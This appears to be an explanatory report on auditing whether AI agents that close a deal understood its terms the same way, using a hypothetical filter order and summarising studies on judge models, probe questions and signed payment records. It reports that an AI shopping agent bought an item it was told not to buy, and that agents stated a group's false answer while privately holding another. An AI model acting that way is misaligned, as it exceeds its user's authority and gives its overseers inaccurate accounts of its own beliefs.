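Hedges such as "roughly" or "I assume" show where a speaker is unsure. Galati and Brennan (2010) describe how people drop their hedges as they settle on what to call something. A hedge that is still there when the deal closes may therefore mark a term that the parties never settled. But checking for hedges only works when somebody has doubts. In the filter deal, the buyer's agent had one meaning of "unit" on file and used the word without hedging, so an auditor who ranked deals by the amount of hedging would put this one among the safest.

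People also adopt each other's terms as they talk. Galati and Brennan explain that by using the same term, two people can signal that they *believe* they are talking about the same thing. That belief may be wrong, as in the filter deal, where both agents used the same terms from start to finish. Language models may also share wording without having influenced each other.

*Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) tested this with tangrams, abstract shapes that have no standard names. One player described a highlighted shape on a board of 20, and the other had to pick it out. The study compared 42 human pairs with 45 pairs of GPT-5 agents. The human pairs got 99.8% of rounds right, and the agent pairs got 95.0%.

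Near the end of a session, the people used about 30% as many content words per round as at the start, while the agents still used about 90%. The people could shorten a long first description to a label such as "the batman" because the pair had already settled what it meant. The agents described each shape at length every time, as in "lime-green three-pronged crown sitting on a wide, low rectangle with a notch".

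To test whether shared wording came from the interaction, the researchers built artificial pairs by matching a round from one pair with a round from another in which the same shape was described at a similar point in the game. Both speakers had talked about that shape before, but never to each other. If a pair's shared words come from its own history, most of them should be absent from the artificial pairs.

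About one in five turns between real human partners contained wording that the pair shared, and the odds of such a turn were nearly seven times those in the artificial pairs. Among agents, 97.9% of turns in real pairs and 98.2% in artificial pairs contained shared wording. The agents' turns averaged about 59 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 7 for people, so two descriptions of the same shape would almost always share some wording. Real agent pairs did reuse shared wording slightly more intensively than artificial pairs in the middle rounds.

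Wang and colleagues tested only GPT-5, which is no longer a recent model, and the agents' games were shorter than the human ones. An auditor can still easily reuse their comparison. Before treating shared wording as a sign of agreement, the auditor can measure how much the supplier's messages overlap with those of a buyer it has never dealt with. Most buyers of the F7 will write about "units", "euros" and delivery dates, so that overlap would probably be high too.

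### The judge as an overhearer

A judge model can look for all of these signs and also use general knowledge, which may include the facts that suppliers often sell filters by the box and that not every financial year starts in January. If asked which words in the filter deal two careful readers could interpret differently, a good model would probably name "unit" and "quarter". But it would name the same words if both firms counted single filters and used calendar quarters, because the six messages could be identical. Models have also scored low when asked directly to list the hidden disagreements in a dialogue.

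Anyone who reads a transcript is like an overhearer. Michael Schober and Herbert Clark showed in 1989 that overhearers understand less than the people being addressed, even if they hear every word. In their experiment, one person described picture cards and another put matching cards in order. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, the people being addressed were nearly perfect. Overhearers who listened from the start got about 80% right in the first round and about 90% by the fourth. Those who started listening in the third round got only 68–73% right, although they could stop and restart the recording.

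The people being addressed could ask questions and hold up the conversation until they understood well enough, and then the pair moved on, whether or not an overhearer had understood. This is consistent with the success of the judges who spotted crossed chats, because they were looking for something visibly out of place, whereas an overhearer in the card task had to work out what a speaker meant. The latecomers' poor results suggest a problem for anyone auditing a repeat order, since the messages in which the two firms settled their shorthand may be in last year's file.

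Wang and colleagues tested seven vision-language models, which take images as well as text, as overhearers. Each model read the transcript of a conversation about baskets or dogs and had to match the descriptions to 13 numbered pictures. The three best models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, averaged 46% to 77% depending on the round and the pictures. The three open models never averaged more than 43%. The human partners had scored 100%, but they could ask questions, and the researchers did not test human overhearers on these conversations.

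The models also did not consistently improve as they read more rounds from the same pair. Giving GPT-4o all four rounds at once lowered its accuracy in the later rounds by 14 to 26 percentage points. Giving a model the description of one picture at a time raised accuracy by 13 to 17 points in three of four tests. All seven models are old, and newer ones may handle long transcripts much better, but asking a judge about one term at a time is still an easy precaution.

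### When the judge can see both maps

In *Seeing Is Not Sharing*, Li and colleagues asked models whether two people currently meant the same thing by an expression, which is closer to an auditor's task than matching a description to a picture. They used the 13,077 labelled expressions from the Map Task and counted both pending and misunderstood ones as not aligned. They told the models in the prompt that landmarks could be missing, duplicated or in different places on the two maps.

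Their main model was Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, an open model with eight billion parameters. In the results below, it read the conversation from its start through the current leg of the route. *Recall* is the share of real cases that the model identified. *Precision* is the share of verdicts of a given kind that were right, and *F1* is the harmonic mean of the two. Macro-F1 averages the F1 for aligned expressions and the F1 for the rest.

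| What the model had besides the text | Macro-F1 | Recall, aligned | Recall, not aligned | Judged aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.591 | 0.590 | 0.677 | 51.5% |
| Both maps | 0.671 | 0.822 | 0.518 | 72.7% |
| Giver's map only | 0.669 | 0.879 | 0.436 | 79.1% |
| Follower's map only | 0.650 | 0.872 | 0.408 | 79.4% |
| Written account of the differences | 0.668 | 0.810 | 0.528 | 71.6% |
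| Blank grey images | 0.407 | 0.220 | 0.910 | 18.4% |

Using both maps together raised macro-F1 from 0.591 to 0.671 but lowered recall on the non-aligned expressions, the ones an auditor is trying to find, from 0.677 to 0.518. Macro-F1 rose because the model recognised more of the aligned expressions, which are the large majority. The model judged 72.7% of expressions "aligned", almost identical to the true rate of 72.1%, so an auditor who checked only that rate would have seen nothing wrong.

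Li and colleagues argue that the model confuses what two people *could* share with what they *have* shared. If a van is on both maps, both people could mean it, but whether they do depends on what they have said to each other, and the model gave this too little weight. A written account of the differences between the maps had nearly the same effect as the images, so the images themselves were not the cause. Blank images, and maps with landmarks from an unrelated pair, made the model reject most expressions. A judge that saw the F7 in both firms' records might likewise conclude that the firms agreed about the F7, even though the records give different numbers of filters per unit.

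The model did worst on true misunderstandings. It recognised 47.3% of them as not aligned from the text alone, 45.6% with both maps and 25.5% with only the follower's map. Random guessing between aligned and not aligned would get 50%. With both maps, the model flagged roughly 3,570 expressions as not aligned. By the published rates, about 110 of these were misunderstandings, 1,780 were pending and 1,680 were aligned. An auditor who checked every flag would find about one misunderstanding per 32 flags and would miss 130 of the 239 misunderstandings.

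The maps also raised the model's average confidence from 0.863 to 0.912, and on non-aligned expressions the typical gap between its confidence and its accuracy grew from 0.235 to 0.403. An auditor therefore can't use the judge's confidence to separate good verdicts from bad ones. With both maps, the model also judged expressions aligned more often when the conversation repeated the landmark, from 55% for landmarks mentioned once to 79% for those mentioned nine times or more. Much of that rise is justified, since people usually do settle what they mean. But the Map Task's duplicated landmarks often fell out of alignment after the speakers had settled on them, and a judge that treats repeated mentions as a sign of alignment is likely to miss this.

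Later messages helped. With no maps and only the current leg up to the expression in question, the model's macro-F1 was 0.439, compared with 0.591 when it also had the earlier conversation and the rest of the leg. Repairs and confirmations often come after the expression they concern, so a judge should have the messages after a term as well as those before it.

Maps also pushed two of the four other models towards "aligned", but they had the opposite effect on Qwen3-VL-4B, and Gemma-3-12B rejected most expressions with or without maps. All five models have between 2 and 12 billion parameters, because Li and colleagues had to fit them on a single graphics processor, and none could reason at length before answering. They are far weaker than the models a firm would now use as a judge, so their exact scores are a poor guide to how a current system would perform. The underlying mistake can affect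 larger models, though. GPT-5 had information about both maps but was slow to detect that a giver had confused the start with the finish.

An auditor can test a judge before relying on it by using two versions of the filter deal, one in which both firms count single filters and another in which the buyer counts boxes. A judge given only the messages can distinguish the versions only by guessing. If it is also given both firms' records and still passes the second version, it has made the mistake that Li and colleagues describe.

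## Asking each party separately what was agreed

The obvious cross-party check, asking both agents "Do you agree on the terms?", would miss the misunderstanding in the filter deal. Both would sincerely say yes, because each would compare the confirmed terms with its own reading and find that they match. To answer correctly, an agent would have to know how the other one reads the deal, and neither does.

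### The illusion of being understood

People overestimate how well they have understood each other even when they know the words are ambiguous. In an experiment from *The Extreme Illusion of Understanding* (2022), 120 pairs of native Mandarin speakers sat back to back. One person said an ambiguous phrase, such as "What have you been up to?", and tried to convey one of four meanings, ranging from a friendly question to an accusation of infidelity. The listener chose from the same four meanings. Both then judged whether the listener had chosen correctly.

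Listeners were right 44% of the time but believed they were right 85% of the time. Speakers believed listeners were right 70% of the time. For 61% of the phrases, both people thought they had succeeded, and in 48% of those cases they were wrong. An auditor who treated agreement between the two as proof of understanding would therefore have been wrong about half the time. Asking how sure they were would hardly have helped, since the average correlation between confidence and accuracy was only 0.17 for listeners and 0.23 for speakers.

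The listeners could not ask questions, so the researchers apply their results mainly to one-way messages such as emails and are more tentative about conversation. But they also cite a 2010 study by Chang and colleagues of hospital interns handing over patients to the next shift. For 60% of the patients, the incoming intern did not pick out the information that the outgoing intern considered most important, yet the interns thought the handovers were high quality. Chang and colleagues found the problem only because they asked both interns about the same patients and compared the answers.

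Readers of contracts make a similar mistake. Solan, Rosenblatt and Osherson (2008), in *False Consensus Bias in Contract Interpretation*, gave laypeople and judges insurance claims that depended on the meaning of a disputed term, such as whether "pollution" caused an injury from sandblasting equipment. Both groups were divided, and people in both overestimated how many others shared their answer. Waldon, Brodsky and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting consensus in legal document interpretation*, ran a larger version with 1,380 people. In one scenario, the question was whether a policy covering damage from winds of at least 55 miles an hour applied when such a wind drove waves from a lake into the policyholder's house. On disputed claims like this one, people's estimates of how many others would agree with them were about 15 percentage points too high.

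In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) estimated that common nouns have at least ten to thirty variants of meaning, and found that people tend to wrongly assume that others share their meaning.

Language models can also misjudge what other agents think. In *Phantom Consensus*, Sheshanarayana, Pal and colleagues (2026) gave four copies of a model the same case, such as an unusual bank transfer, and had each decide privately whether to proceed, block it or send it for review. The agents then read comments that hinted at a wrong decision, and each estimated what the group had privately decided. Across nine models, these estimates differed from the other agents' majority decision 56% to 77% of the time. The researchers wrote the comments to mislead, so the rates don't measure how often agents misjudge each other in ordinary work. Once the agents could see each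 other's private decisions, most of the models became about as accurate as they had been alone. An auditor should therefore ask each agent only for its own reading, and compare the readings afterwards.

### Writing probe questions

Liu and colleagues turned this idea into a procedure. It relies on *probe questions*, which an auditor puts to each party separately so that different answers reveal a mismatch. There are four steps:

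1. A language model reads the transcript and the parties' public roles. It writes a few multiple-choice questions about points on which the parties seem to agree.
2. Each party answers every question alone, from its own understanding. It doesn't see the other party's answers or try to guess them.
3. Software compares the options chosen. A question is *divergent* if two parties chose different ones.
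4. A reviewer discards divergent questions that reveal only a trivial difference, concern something the parties had already debated, or repeat an earlier question. In real meetings the participants do this themselves.

Fixed options remove the need for a judge model to decide whether two free-text answers mean the same thing. A model proposes the questions, but the parties' choices show whether they understand the agreement differently.

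Liu and colleagues instruct the question-writing model to offer two to four options, all plausible and none worded to look like the right one. Each question should cover a single point and ask about a concrete decision or outcome. For the filter deal, an auditor might try these three:

| Probe question | Options | Buyer's agent | Supplier's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many individual filters will arrive? | A: exactly 400; B: more than 400; C: fewer than 400 | B | A |
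| What is the last day on which delivery would be on time? | A: 31 March; B: an earlier day; C: a later day | A | C |
| How many units does the order cover? | A: exactly 400; B: more than 400; C: fewer than 400 | A | A |

The third question is a bad one, because it reuses the ambiguous word "units" and both agents therefore give the same answer.

The first question works even if the auditor doesn't know about boxes of ten, because "more than 400" is the right option for a buyer who expects packs of any size. If the only options had been 400 and 800, the buyer's agent would have had no correct option to choose.

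It is also better to ask a party what it expects to happen than what the two parties agreed. Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026) show in *Believed but Not Said* that agents can answer these questions differently. They had ten agents discuss a factual question, three of which repeatedly asserted a false answer. After each round, they privately asked each of the other seven for its answer. The seven gave the false answer in private in 51.6% of turns but endorsed it in the discussion in only 19.7%, so asking privately uncovered many false answers that did not appear in the transcript.

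Huang and colleagues then changed the wording of the question at the end of the discussion. In 13.7% of cases, an agent said the group had settled on the false answer but gave the true one when asked for its own. Similarly, the buyer's agent may just quote the line about 400 units if an auditor asks what the parties agreed. To say what will come off the lorry, the agent has to apply its own reading of that line.

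### Testing models on planted mismatches

Real transcripts don't come with a list of their hidden mismatches, so Liu and colleagues created dialogues with known mismatches. They used GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, in two stages. In the first, the model invented a work meeting based on the title and abstract of a real publication. It gave each of the two participants a public role, private goals and some unstated assumptions. It also planted two to four mismatches between the participants, choosing details that a careful colleague would not think to clarify.

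GPT-5.4 then wrote the conversation, along with each speaker's private thoughts at every turn. The speakers had to touch on every planted mismatch, but they could spell out what they meant only in their thoughts. GPT-5.4 also graded the drafts. A draft that fell short got one revision, and Liu and colleagues discarded it if it still fell short. The final dataset has 1,200 dialogues for training, 120 for validation and 300 for testing, across six fields that include business, medicine and law.

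To score a set of questions, Liu and colleagues had Gemini-3-Flash, a Google model, play each participant, given that participant's private details. GPT-5.4 then reviewed the questions that drew different answers. They measured recall against the planted mismatches. A question that drew no difference or failed the review lowered precision, while one that revealed a real but unplanted mismatch counted towards neither measure.

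Nine models tried the task in two ways. In direct prompting, the model listed the hidden disagreements in the dialogue. In probing, it wrote questions for the simulated participants.

| Model | F1, direct prompting | F1, probing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 32.2% | 49.5% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro Preview | 33.8% | 43.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.0% | 42.9% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 25.3% | 41.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 25.8% | 40.0% |
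| GLM-5.1 | 26.6% | 39.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 22.4% | 38.1% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 24.9% | 37.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 22.3% | 28.0% |

Probing helped every model, by 13.5 points on average. But even GPT-5.4 missed about four in ten of the planted mismatches, and more than half of its scored questions revealed no mismatch. Stronger models have come out since, and the test included no Anthropic models, so the best models at the end of 2026 may score higher.

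Liu and colleagues also trained a small model for the task, IoA-Prober-8B. They started from Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, and trained it on successful questions that GPT-5.4 had written for 300 of the dialogues. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote several sets of questions for each dialogue and sets with a higher F1 earned more reward. Its F1 on the test dialogues rose from 28.0% to 51.8%. Its lead over GPT-5.4 could be due to chance (*p* = 0.14), and the small model was trained on dialogues from the same generator as the test dialogues.

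Much of the difficulty lies in choosing which answers to offer. In the dialogue about insider-trading software, the manager and the data scientist agree to "refresh the graph". GPT-5.4 asked what they expected to change and offered new data, new construction logic, both, or neither. Each participant chose "both", which hid the difference in what they meant. IoA-Prober-8B asked almost the same question, but offered an update to the data alone, a change in how the graph represents events, or a complete replacement of the build process. The manager chose the data update, and the data scientist chose the change in how the graph represents events.

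In another test with a similar result, Liu and colleagues had GPT-5.4 pick the four most ambiguous expressions in each dialogue and write a question about each. Its F1 fell to 9.7%, while Gemini-3.1-Pro Preview scored 39.9% with the same method. The two models picked expressions tied to planted mismatches about equally often, but GPT-5.4 tended to list general senses of a word, and one sense often covered both participants' readings. An auditor who offers a term's dictionary senses as options is likely to have the same problem.

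### What private context adds

To find out what held the models back, Liu and colleagues gave three of them information that an outside observer would not have: the speakers' thoughts at each turn, their private goals and unstated assumptions, or both.

| F1 with | GPT-5.4 | Gemini-3.1-Pro Preview | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript and public roles | 49.5% | 43.0% | 28.0% |
| Plus thoughts | 74.1% | 75.4% | 50.9% |
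| Plus goals and assumptions | 82.0% | 82.0% | 75.8% |
| Plus all of these | 84.4% | 82.1% | 76.4% |

The small Qwen3-8B model did far better with the private context than GPT-5.4 did without it. Liu and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is missing information, which better general reasoning alone is unlikely to overcome.

The first part of that conclusion is well supported, but 84.4% is probably too optimistic for an auditor working from real records. The invented profiles state each person's assumptions in plain sentences, and the simulated participants used those sentences to answer the questions. The buyer in the filter deal has an item list rather than a note saying "we assume that a unit is a box of ten", and somebody would have to notice that one line of the list matters.

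The second part is less certain. Without any private context, GPT-5.4 still scored 21.5 points higher than Qwen3-8B, and training raised the smaller model's score by 23.8 points. A question-writer also doesn't need to know the two readings, as long as its answer options distinguish between them.

In the asset managers' dialogue, the two colleagues agree on an "internal pilot". The researcher means a portfolio on paper, and the strategist means an account holding the firm's own money. The transcript doesn't reveal this difference, and none of IoA-Prober-8B's questions covered it. A question from GPT-5.4 did, but one of the answer options was "a seeded model portfolio or shadow strategy", which fit both readings, and both colleagues chose it. A question about whether real money would be at stake would have exposed the mismatch without access to their private context.

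For routine deals, an auditor can keep a list of questions like this. If it always asks how many individual items will arrive, it doesn't need to guess which buyers order by the box. But many of the answers will match, and the time the parties spent on those questions will have been wasted.

### Eighteen real meetings

The method also found mismatches that had not been set up in advance. Liu and colleagues recorded 18 working meetings with 43 participants, mostly about research and software, lasting 35 minutes on average. Three models each wrote a set of questions from each transcript. The participants answered all three sets alone, without knowing which model had written which. They then saw the questions they had answered differently, and each participant labelled these as valid or invalid.

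| | Qwen3-8B | GPT-5.4 | IoA-Prober-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed mismatches per meeting | 1.67 | 1.89 | 2.89 |
| Divergent questions judged valid | 88.2% | 94.4% | 94.5% |
| Pooled recall | 31.0% | 37.9% | 52.9% |

Here the small model's lead over GPT-5.4 was statistically significant. The three models together found 87 distinct mismatches, and a model's pooled recall is the share of those that it found. This leaves out any mismatches that all three missed, so the true recall is probably lower.

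The 94.5% depends on a lenient rule, under which a single participant's vote was enough to make a question valid. IoA-Prober-8B's questions produced 55 splits, and the number that survive depends on how many participants had to agree:

| Who had to call the question valid | Valid questions | Per meeting | Share of the 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one participant | 52 | 2.89 | 94.5% |
| A majority | 34 | 1.89 | 61.8% |
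| Everyone | 22 | 1.22 | 40.0% |

Liu and colleagues prefer the lenient rule because a hidden mismatch may be recognisable only to the person whose reading differs. That is reasonable for a tool that prompts colleagues to talk, but an auditor should want more than one side's word before telling two firms that they misunderstood each other. Even by the strictest count, there was more than one mismatch per meeting, among people who already worked together and had no obvious reason to mislead each other.

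### Gains for teams of agents

If probe questions reveal real mismatches, agents that use them should do better work. Liu and colleagues tested this on two benchmarks. BigCodeBench-Hard has 148 programming tasks, and two agents discussed each one before one of them wrote the code. HiddenBench, described in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025), has 65 decision tasks for groups. Each member has only part of the relevant information, and the group can identify the right decision only by combining the parts.

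After the usual discussion, the agents answered probe questions separately. If any answers differed, they held another discussion in which each agent had to name the assumption behind its choice and respond to the other's. For comparison, Liu and colleagues also had agents look through the discussion themselves for disagreements they might still have. All of the agents in this table ran on Qwen3-8B:

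| After the usual discussion | BigCodeBench-Hard | HiddenBench |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 21.6% | 24.6% |
| Agents look for disagreements themselves | 21.0% | 26.2% |
| Probe questions by Qwen3-8B | 21.6% | 27.7% |
| Probe questions by GPT-5.4 | 25.0% | 33.8% |
| Probe questions by IoA-Prober-8B | 25.0% | 35.4% |

The check in the second row, a version of "do we agree?", failed unexpectedly because at least one agent reported a possible disagreement in every HiddenBench task. The answers therefore could not show which tasks involved real disagreement. The agents then talked for more than seven extra rounds per task and gained only 1.6 points.

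Comparing Qwen3-8B with IoA-Prober-8B also helps to rule out extra discussion as the cause of the gains. On HiddenBench, both models' questions reopened the discussion in 89.2% of tasks and led to a similar number of extra rounds (1.57 for Qwen3-8B and 1.74 for IoA-Prober-8B). Yet Qwen3-8B's questions added 3.1 points, while IoA-Prober-8B's added 10.8. Teams of GPT-5.4 agents also improved with IoA-Prober-8B's questions, from 28.4% to 31.1% on the programming tasks and from 66.2% to 73.8% on HiddenBench.

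However, the gain of 10.8 points on HiddenBench amounts to only seven tasks, and the gain of 3.4 points on BigCodeBench-Hard to only five. HiddenBench is also an imperfect test of hidden mismatches, because a group can fail simply because someone doesn't mention a fact. A pointed question may have helped by bringing that fact into the discussion, even if the agents had not misunderstood each other.

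### When the answers mislead

GPT-5.4 was instructed to keep each speaker's interpretation out of the benchmark dialogues, so they lack most of what a transcript-level check looks for. This may make direct prompting look worse than it would on ordinary transcripts, and the number of mismatches per dialogue doesn't measure how common they are in practice. Liu and colleagues address this concern with the 18 meetings, where nobody planted mismatches.

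Their scoring also penalises some questions that an auditor would value. Of IoA-Prober-8B's 652 failed questions, 149 were about a real difference that the dialogue had already partly revealed. These count as errors in a test of *hidden* mismatches, but two firms would still want to know about a visible difference that neither had noticed.

The simulated participants are another weak point because they may be more consistent than real agents. When Liu and colleagues asked the same questions five times, the two participants gave their most common answers 97.7% and 96.8% of the time. Shuffling the questions and options left the outcome unchanged for about 93% of questions. Consistency is easy for a participant whose profile spells out its assumptions. A real purchasing agent may look up the item list on one occasion and guess on the next.

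Even a little inconsistency in agents' answers produces false alarms. If two agents interpret an agreement the same way but depart from that interpretation as often as the simulated participants did, they will give different answers to about one question in twenty. An auditor should therefore repeat the question with the options in a different order before reporting a mismatch. It is also worth reporting when an agent's own answers keep changing, because the agent may have no settled interpretation to compare.

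Matching answers can also mislead. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) examined the internal activity of agents that had given in to a unanimous majority. The agents still represented the premise behind their original answer while stating the majority's. Similarly, an agent could repeat the other side's wording to an auditor but later act on its own records.

A harder problem is that an auditor's question can create the disagreement it appears to reveal. Suppose an auditor asks each agent who pays the return freight if some filters arrive damaged. The buyer's agent says the supplier does, and the supplier's agent says the buyer does, but neither had thought about it until the auditor asked. Their contract has a gap, and the question has made it look as if they misunderstood each other.

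Unusual cases are especially likely to cause this. Solan and colleagues point out that everyone counts a table as furniture, but people differ over a lamp. Likewise, an auditor who asks about strange enough deliveries can probably get any two firms to disagree about what "delivered" means. It is safer to ask about outcomes the deal will certainly have, such as the number of filters and the date, and to add the option "I had not considered this".

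Liu and colleagues acknowledge the risk and warn against writing questions to manufacture disagreement. Their review step is meant to remove differences that come only from the wording, and in the meetings the participants themselves decided which differences those were. They also recommend that every participant consent in advance and see the questions and results, and that people treat a split as a reason to talk.

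These safeguards assume that everyone wants to be understood. Liu and colleagues designed the method for collaborators with a shared goal, and their experiments don't test parties who gain by giving a false answer. A buyer and a supplier share only some goals. Once the shipment has arrived, the buyer has a reason to say that it always expected 4,000 filters, whether or not it did. Courts face the same problem, so judges don't treat a dispute over a term as proof that it is ambiguous. If they did, Solan and colleagues explain, lawyers could coach their clients to say that they disagreed.

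An auditor can make self-serving answers less tempting by asking before the deal becomes binding, when the parties are less likely to know which reading will benefit them, and by collecting both sets of answers before revealing either. It can also ask each agent for the record behind its choice. If the buyer's item list already listed the F7 in boxes of ten before the first message, that is much stronger evidence of the buyer's reading than its choice of option B.

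## Rebuilding each party's reading from its own records

An auditor can work out how each side read the agreement from what that side recorded at the time. By the time the two firms dispute the filters, the agents that made the deal may not be available to question. Their sessions ended in February, and either firm may have moved to a newer model since. Staff can still answer for their firms, but each firm now knows which reading would save it money. Working from records takes longer than live questioning, but most of the records date from before anyone had a reason to distort them.

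### What each side should keep

| Record | What it can show | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Messages as received | The text and attachments this agent actually got, in order | Both sides usually have the same words |
| Instructions | The agent's goals and limits, such as a ceiling of 13 euros a unit | A ceiling per unit leaves the unit undefined |
| Retrieved documents | Definitions the agent had in front of it, such as an item list with boxes of ten | The firm may own a document that the agent never opened |
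| Tool calls and results | The values the agent worked with, such as stock up to 30 April | A result without its query can be impossible to interpret |
| Memory | Conventions carried over from earlier deals | Agents overwrite it, so only a copy from the day is any use |
| Model version and settings | What an auditor needs to run the agent again | Nothing about the reading by itself |
| The deal as entered in the party's own system | The reading in the firm's own units, before any dispute | A person or a conversion program may have made the entry |
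| Later actions | What the party did in reliance on the deal, such as clearing shelf space | They may reflect a mistake or later news |

An auditor can tell which kind of quarter the supplier's agent had in mind from one of its tool calls, a stock query that ran to 30 April. The supplier's documents aren't enough to establish this, because the supplier presumably knows both calendar quarters and its own financial ones.

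Firms also need to keep documents as they stood at the time of the agreement. If the buyer corrects its item list in April, the April version doesn't show what its agent read in February. The retrieval log should show whether the agent opened the list. If it didn't, the agent may have interpreted "unit" differently from the purchasing system, and the buyer would need to sort out that internal misunderstanding first.

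Records from several companies may also be hard to connect. Stuff's *An AI agent spent your money. Can anyone prove you authorised it* (2026) gives the example of a shopper who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than 30 dollars but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway. The retailer has an order from the shopper's account, the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has the charge. All three records may be accurate, yet nothing in them links the charge to the task. The article proposes giving each task a unique reference number that is included in every request and in each company's records.

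It also recommends that the provider keep the user's original words beside the structured limits derived from them, so that an investigator can check the translation. For the filter deal, this could be the best record. If the buyer's purchasing manager asked for "4,000 F7s" and the agent turned that into 400 units, comparing the two would settle most questions about the buyer's side.

### Written reasoning

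Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, but even if a firm keeps this text, it often won't show how the agent understood each term. An agent that never doubted what a unit was has no reason to write about it. For example, it could write "12.50 is below the ceiling of 13" whether it took the unit to be a box or a single filter.

Even when the text mentions an ambiguity, the agent may not have acted on it. Zhu and colleagues asked models whether the two people in a Map Task conversation meant the same landmark. In misunderstandings that both GPT-5 and Qwen3.6, an open model from Alibaba, had missed, the models' written reasons listed both of the instruction giver's candidate landmarks and then concluded that the two people were aligned. An auditor who saw the ambiguity mentioned in those reasons would have been wrong to infer that the model took it into account. The prompt also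 asked for the answer before the reason, so the model may have composed the reason to justify an answer it had already given.

An auditor can still use an agent's written reasoning as a lead. If the buyer's agent wrote about boxes of ten, the next step is to look for the retrieval that returned that quantity. Where the reasoning conflicts with the tool calls, the tool calls are more reliable evidence of what the agent did.

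### What signed records establish

Another weakness of ordinary logs is that their owner can edit them. Signed records address this, and the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is a detailed example. Google announced AP2, which lets agents pay on behalf of users, in September 2025. It has since donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards, and at the same time released version 0.2, which was still the documented version in late August 2026.

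AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* specification uses signed documents called mandates. A Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a Payment Mandate covers how it may pay. Either kind can be open, which sets limits for a future purchase, or closed, which approves a particular one.

| Record | Who signs it | What it fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Checkout | The merchant | The items, prices and terms on offer |
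| Open mandates, used when the user will be absent | The user, or a trusted provider of the agent | Limits such as permitted merchants, items and budget |
| Closed mandates | The user or trusted provider if the user is present, otherwise the agent | Approval of one checkout and its payment |
| Checkout Receipt | The merchant | Whether the merchant accepted the Checkout Mandate |
| Payment Receipt | The merchant's payment processor | Whether the processor accepted the Payment Mandate |

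The agent must get the user's approval through a "trusted surface", a screen that runs on ordinary code without a language model. The closed mandates carry a *hash* of the merchant's checkout, a short string computed from the checkout data. Changing a single character of the data changes the hash. In a dispute, an investigator recomputes the hash and checks whether the mandates and receipts match. If they do, they count under the specification as evidence of "what the user, and each role saw".

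If the filter deal had gone through AP2, the supplier would have signed a checkout for 400 of item F7 at 12 euros each, for a total of 4,800 euros. The buyer's agent would have signed its approval, and every check would have passed. The signatures would record what each side saw and prove that neither firm had changed the text. They would also settle whether the agent had permission to buy, since 12 euros is under its ceiling. But they would not show how many filters the buyer expected.

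AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* uses the purchase of a pair of gold trainers for 199 dollars as its worked example. The product has an identifier, a title, a price and a currency, and the order line has a quantity. There is no field for the unit of measure, and the only delivery term is "Standard Shipping". When a user sets limits in advance, the merchant's software checks items by identifier and count, so a limit of 400 F7s would match the supplier's checkout whatever the buyer meant by it.

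AP2 leaves the contents of the checkout to the commerce protocol it runs inside, and a good protocol can specify what a quantity counts. In the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), the business determines the sale basis of each item, and the quantity is a whole number of steps in that basis. UCP's *AP2 Mandates* requires the mandate to contain the full checkout, so the buyer's side signs a copy that includes the seller's signature. The supplier could therefore show that it had offered single filters and that the buyer's side had signed a copy of that offer. But only the buyer's records can show whether its agent copied the 400 into a purchasing system that counts boxes.

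These protocols mainly address a different problem, which is whether an agent stayed within its user's authority. Nishant Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, describes the mandates as a durable record of consent. He also writes of preventing "semantic fragmentation", but he means that rival protocols might represent consent in incompatible ways, not that two firms might attach different meanings to one word. The card industry's effort has a similar aim. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that EMVCo, which maintains technical standards for card payments, is developing a way for merchants, card issuers and networks to find out what a consumer authorised an agent to do.

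### Resolving each term from one side at a time

With both sides' records in hand, the tempting next step is to lay them next to each other and read. A judge that can see both sides tends to credit each party with knowledge that only the other one has, as in the Map Task experiments. It is safer to finish one side before opening the other:

1. List the questions to answer, each about an outcome in the world, as with probe questions.
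2. Give one reviewer, a person or a model, the messages and the buyer's records up to the close of the deal. For each question, the reviewer writes down an answer, the record that supports it, and any other answer those records would allow.
3. Have a different reviewer, or a fresh session of the same model, do the same with the messages and the supplier's records.
4. Compare the answers. A question stays unresolved if either side's records support no answer, or more than one.
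5. Check the answers against what each party did after closing but before the dispute.

The filter deal comes out like this:

| Question | Buyer's records | Supplier's records | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which product? | F7, from the item list | F7, from the catalogue | Same |
| How many individual filters? | 4,000: the order is for 400 and the item list has boxes of ten | 400: the order is for 400 and the catalogue has single filters | Different |
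| Price of each filter? | 1.20 euros | 12 euros | Different |
| Total? | 4,800 euros | 4,800 euros | Same |
| Last day for delivery? | 31 March, the date on the agent's file | 30 April, the last day of the stock query | Different |
| Who pays to return damaged filters? | No record | No record | Unresolved |

The price difference follows from the difference in quantity, so the auditor has found two mismatches and one gap. Suppose the buyer also cleared shelf space for 400 boxes in early March, and the supplier's warehouse set aside 400 filters. Neither firm would have had a reason to stage these preparations for an auditor, so they support the reconstructed quantities.

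Step 2 requires a supporting record because a reviewer can fill gaps in the records with its own assumptions. A model that takes "unit" to mean a single item will read it that way in both firms' files if neither defines it, and will report that the firms agree. If the supplier had deleted its stock query, an honest reviewer would have had to write "31 March or 30 April" instead of choosing one date.

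### Does separating the sides help?

Zhu and colleagues tested this idea on the Map Task in two ways, both using the same 200 expressions from 51 conversations. Half the expressions referred to landmarks that appear twice on the giver's map. The follower had misunderstood 43 of these expressions, and the other 57 were still pending because the follower couldn't link them to any landmark. The remaining 100 were controls that both people had understood, and they referred to landmarks that were the same on both maps.

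In the first test, a model saw either one person's map or both maps, along with the conversation so far. The difference was huge:

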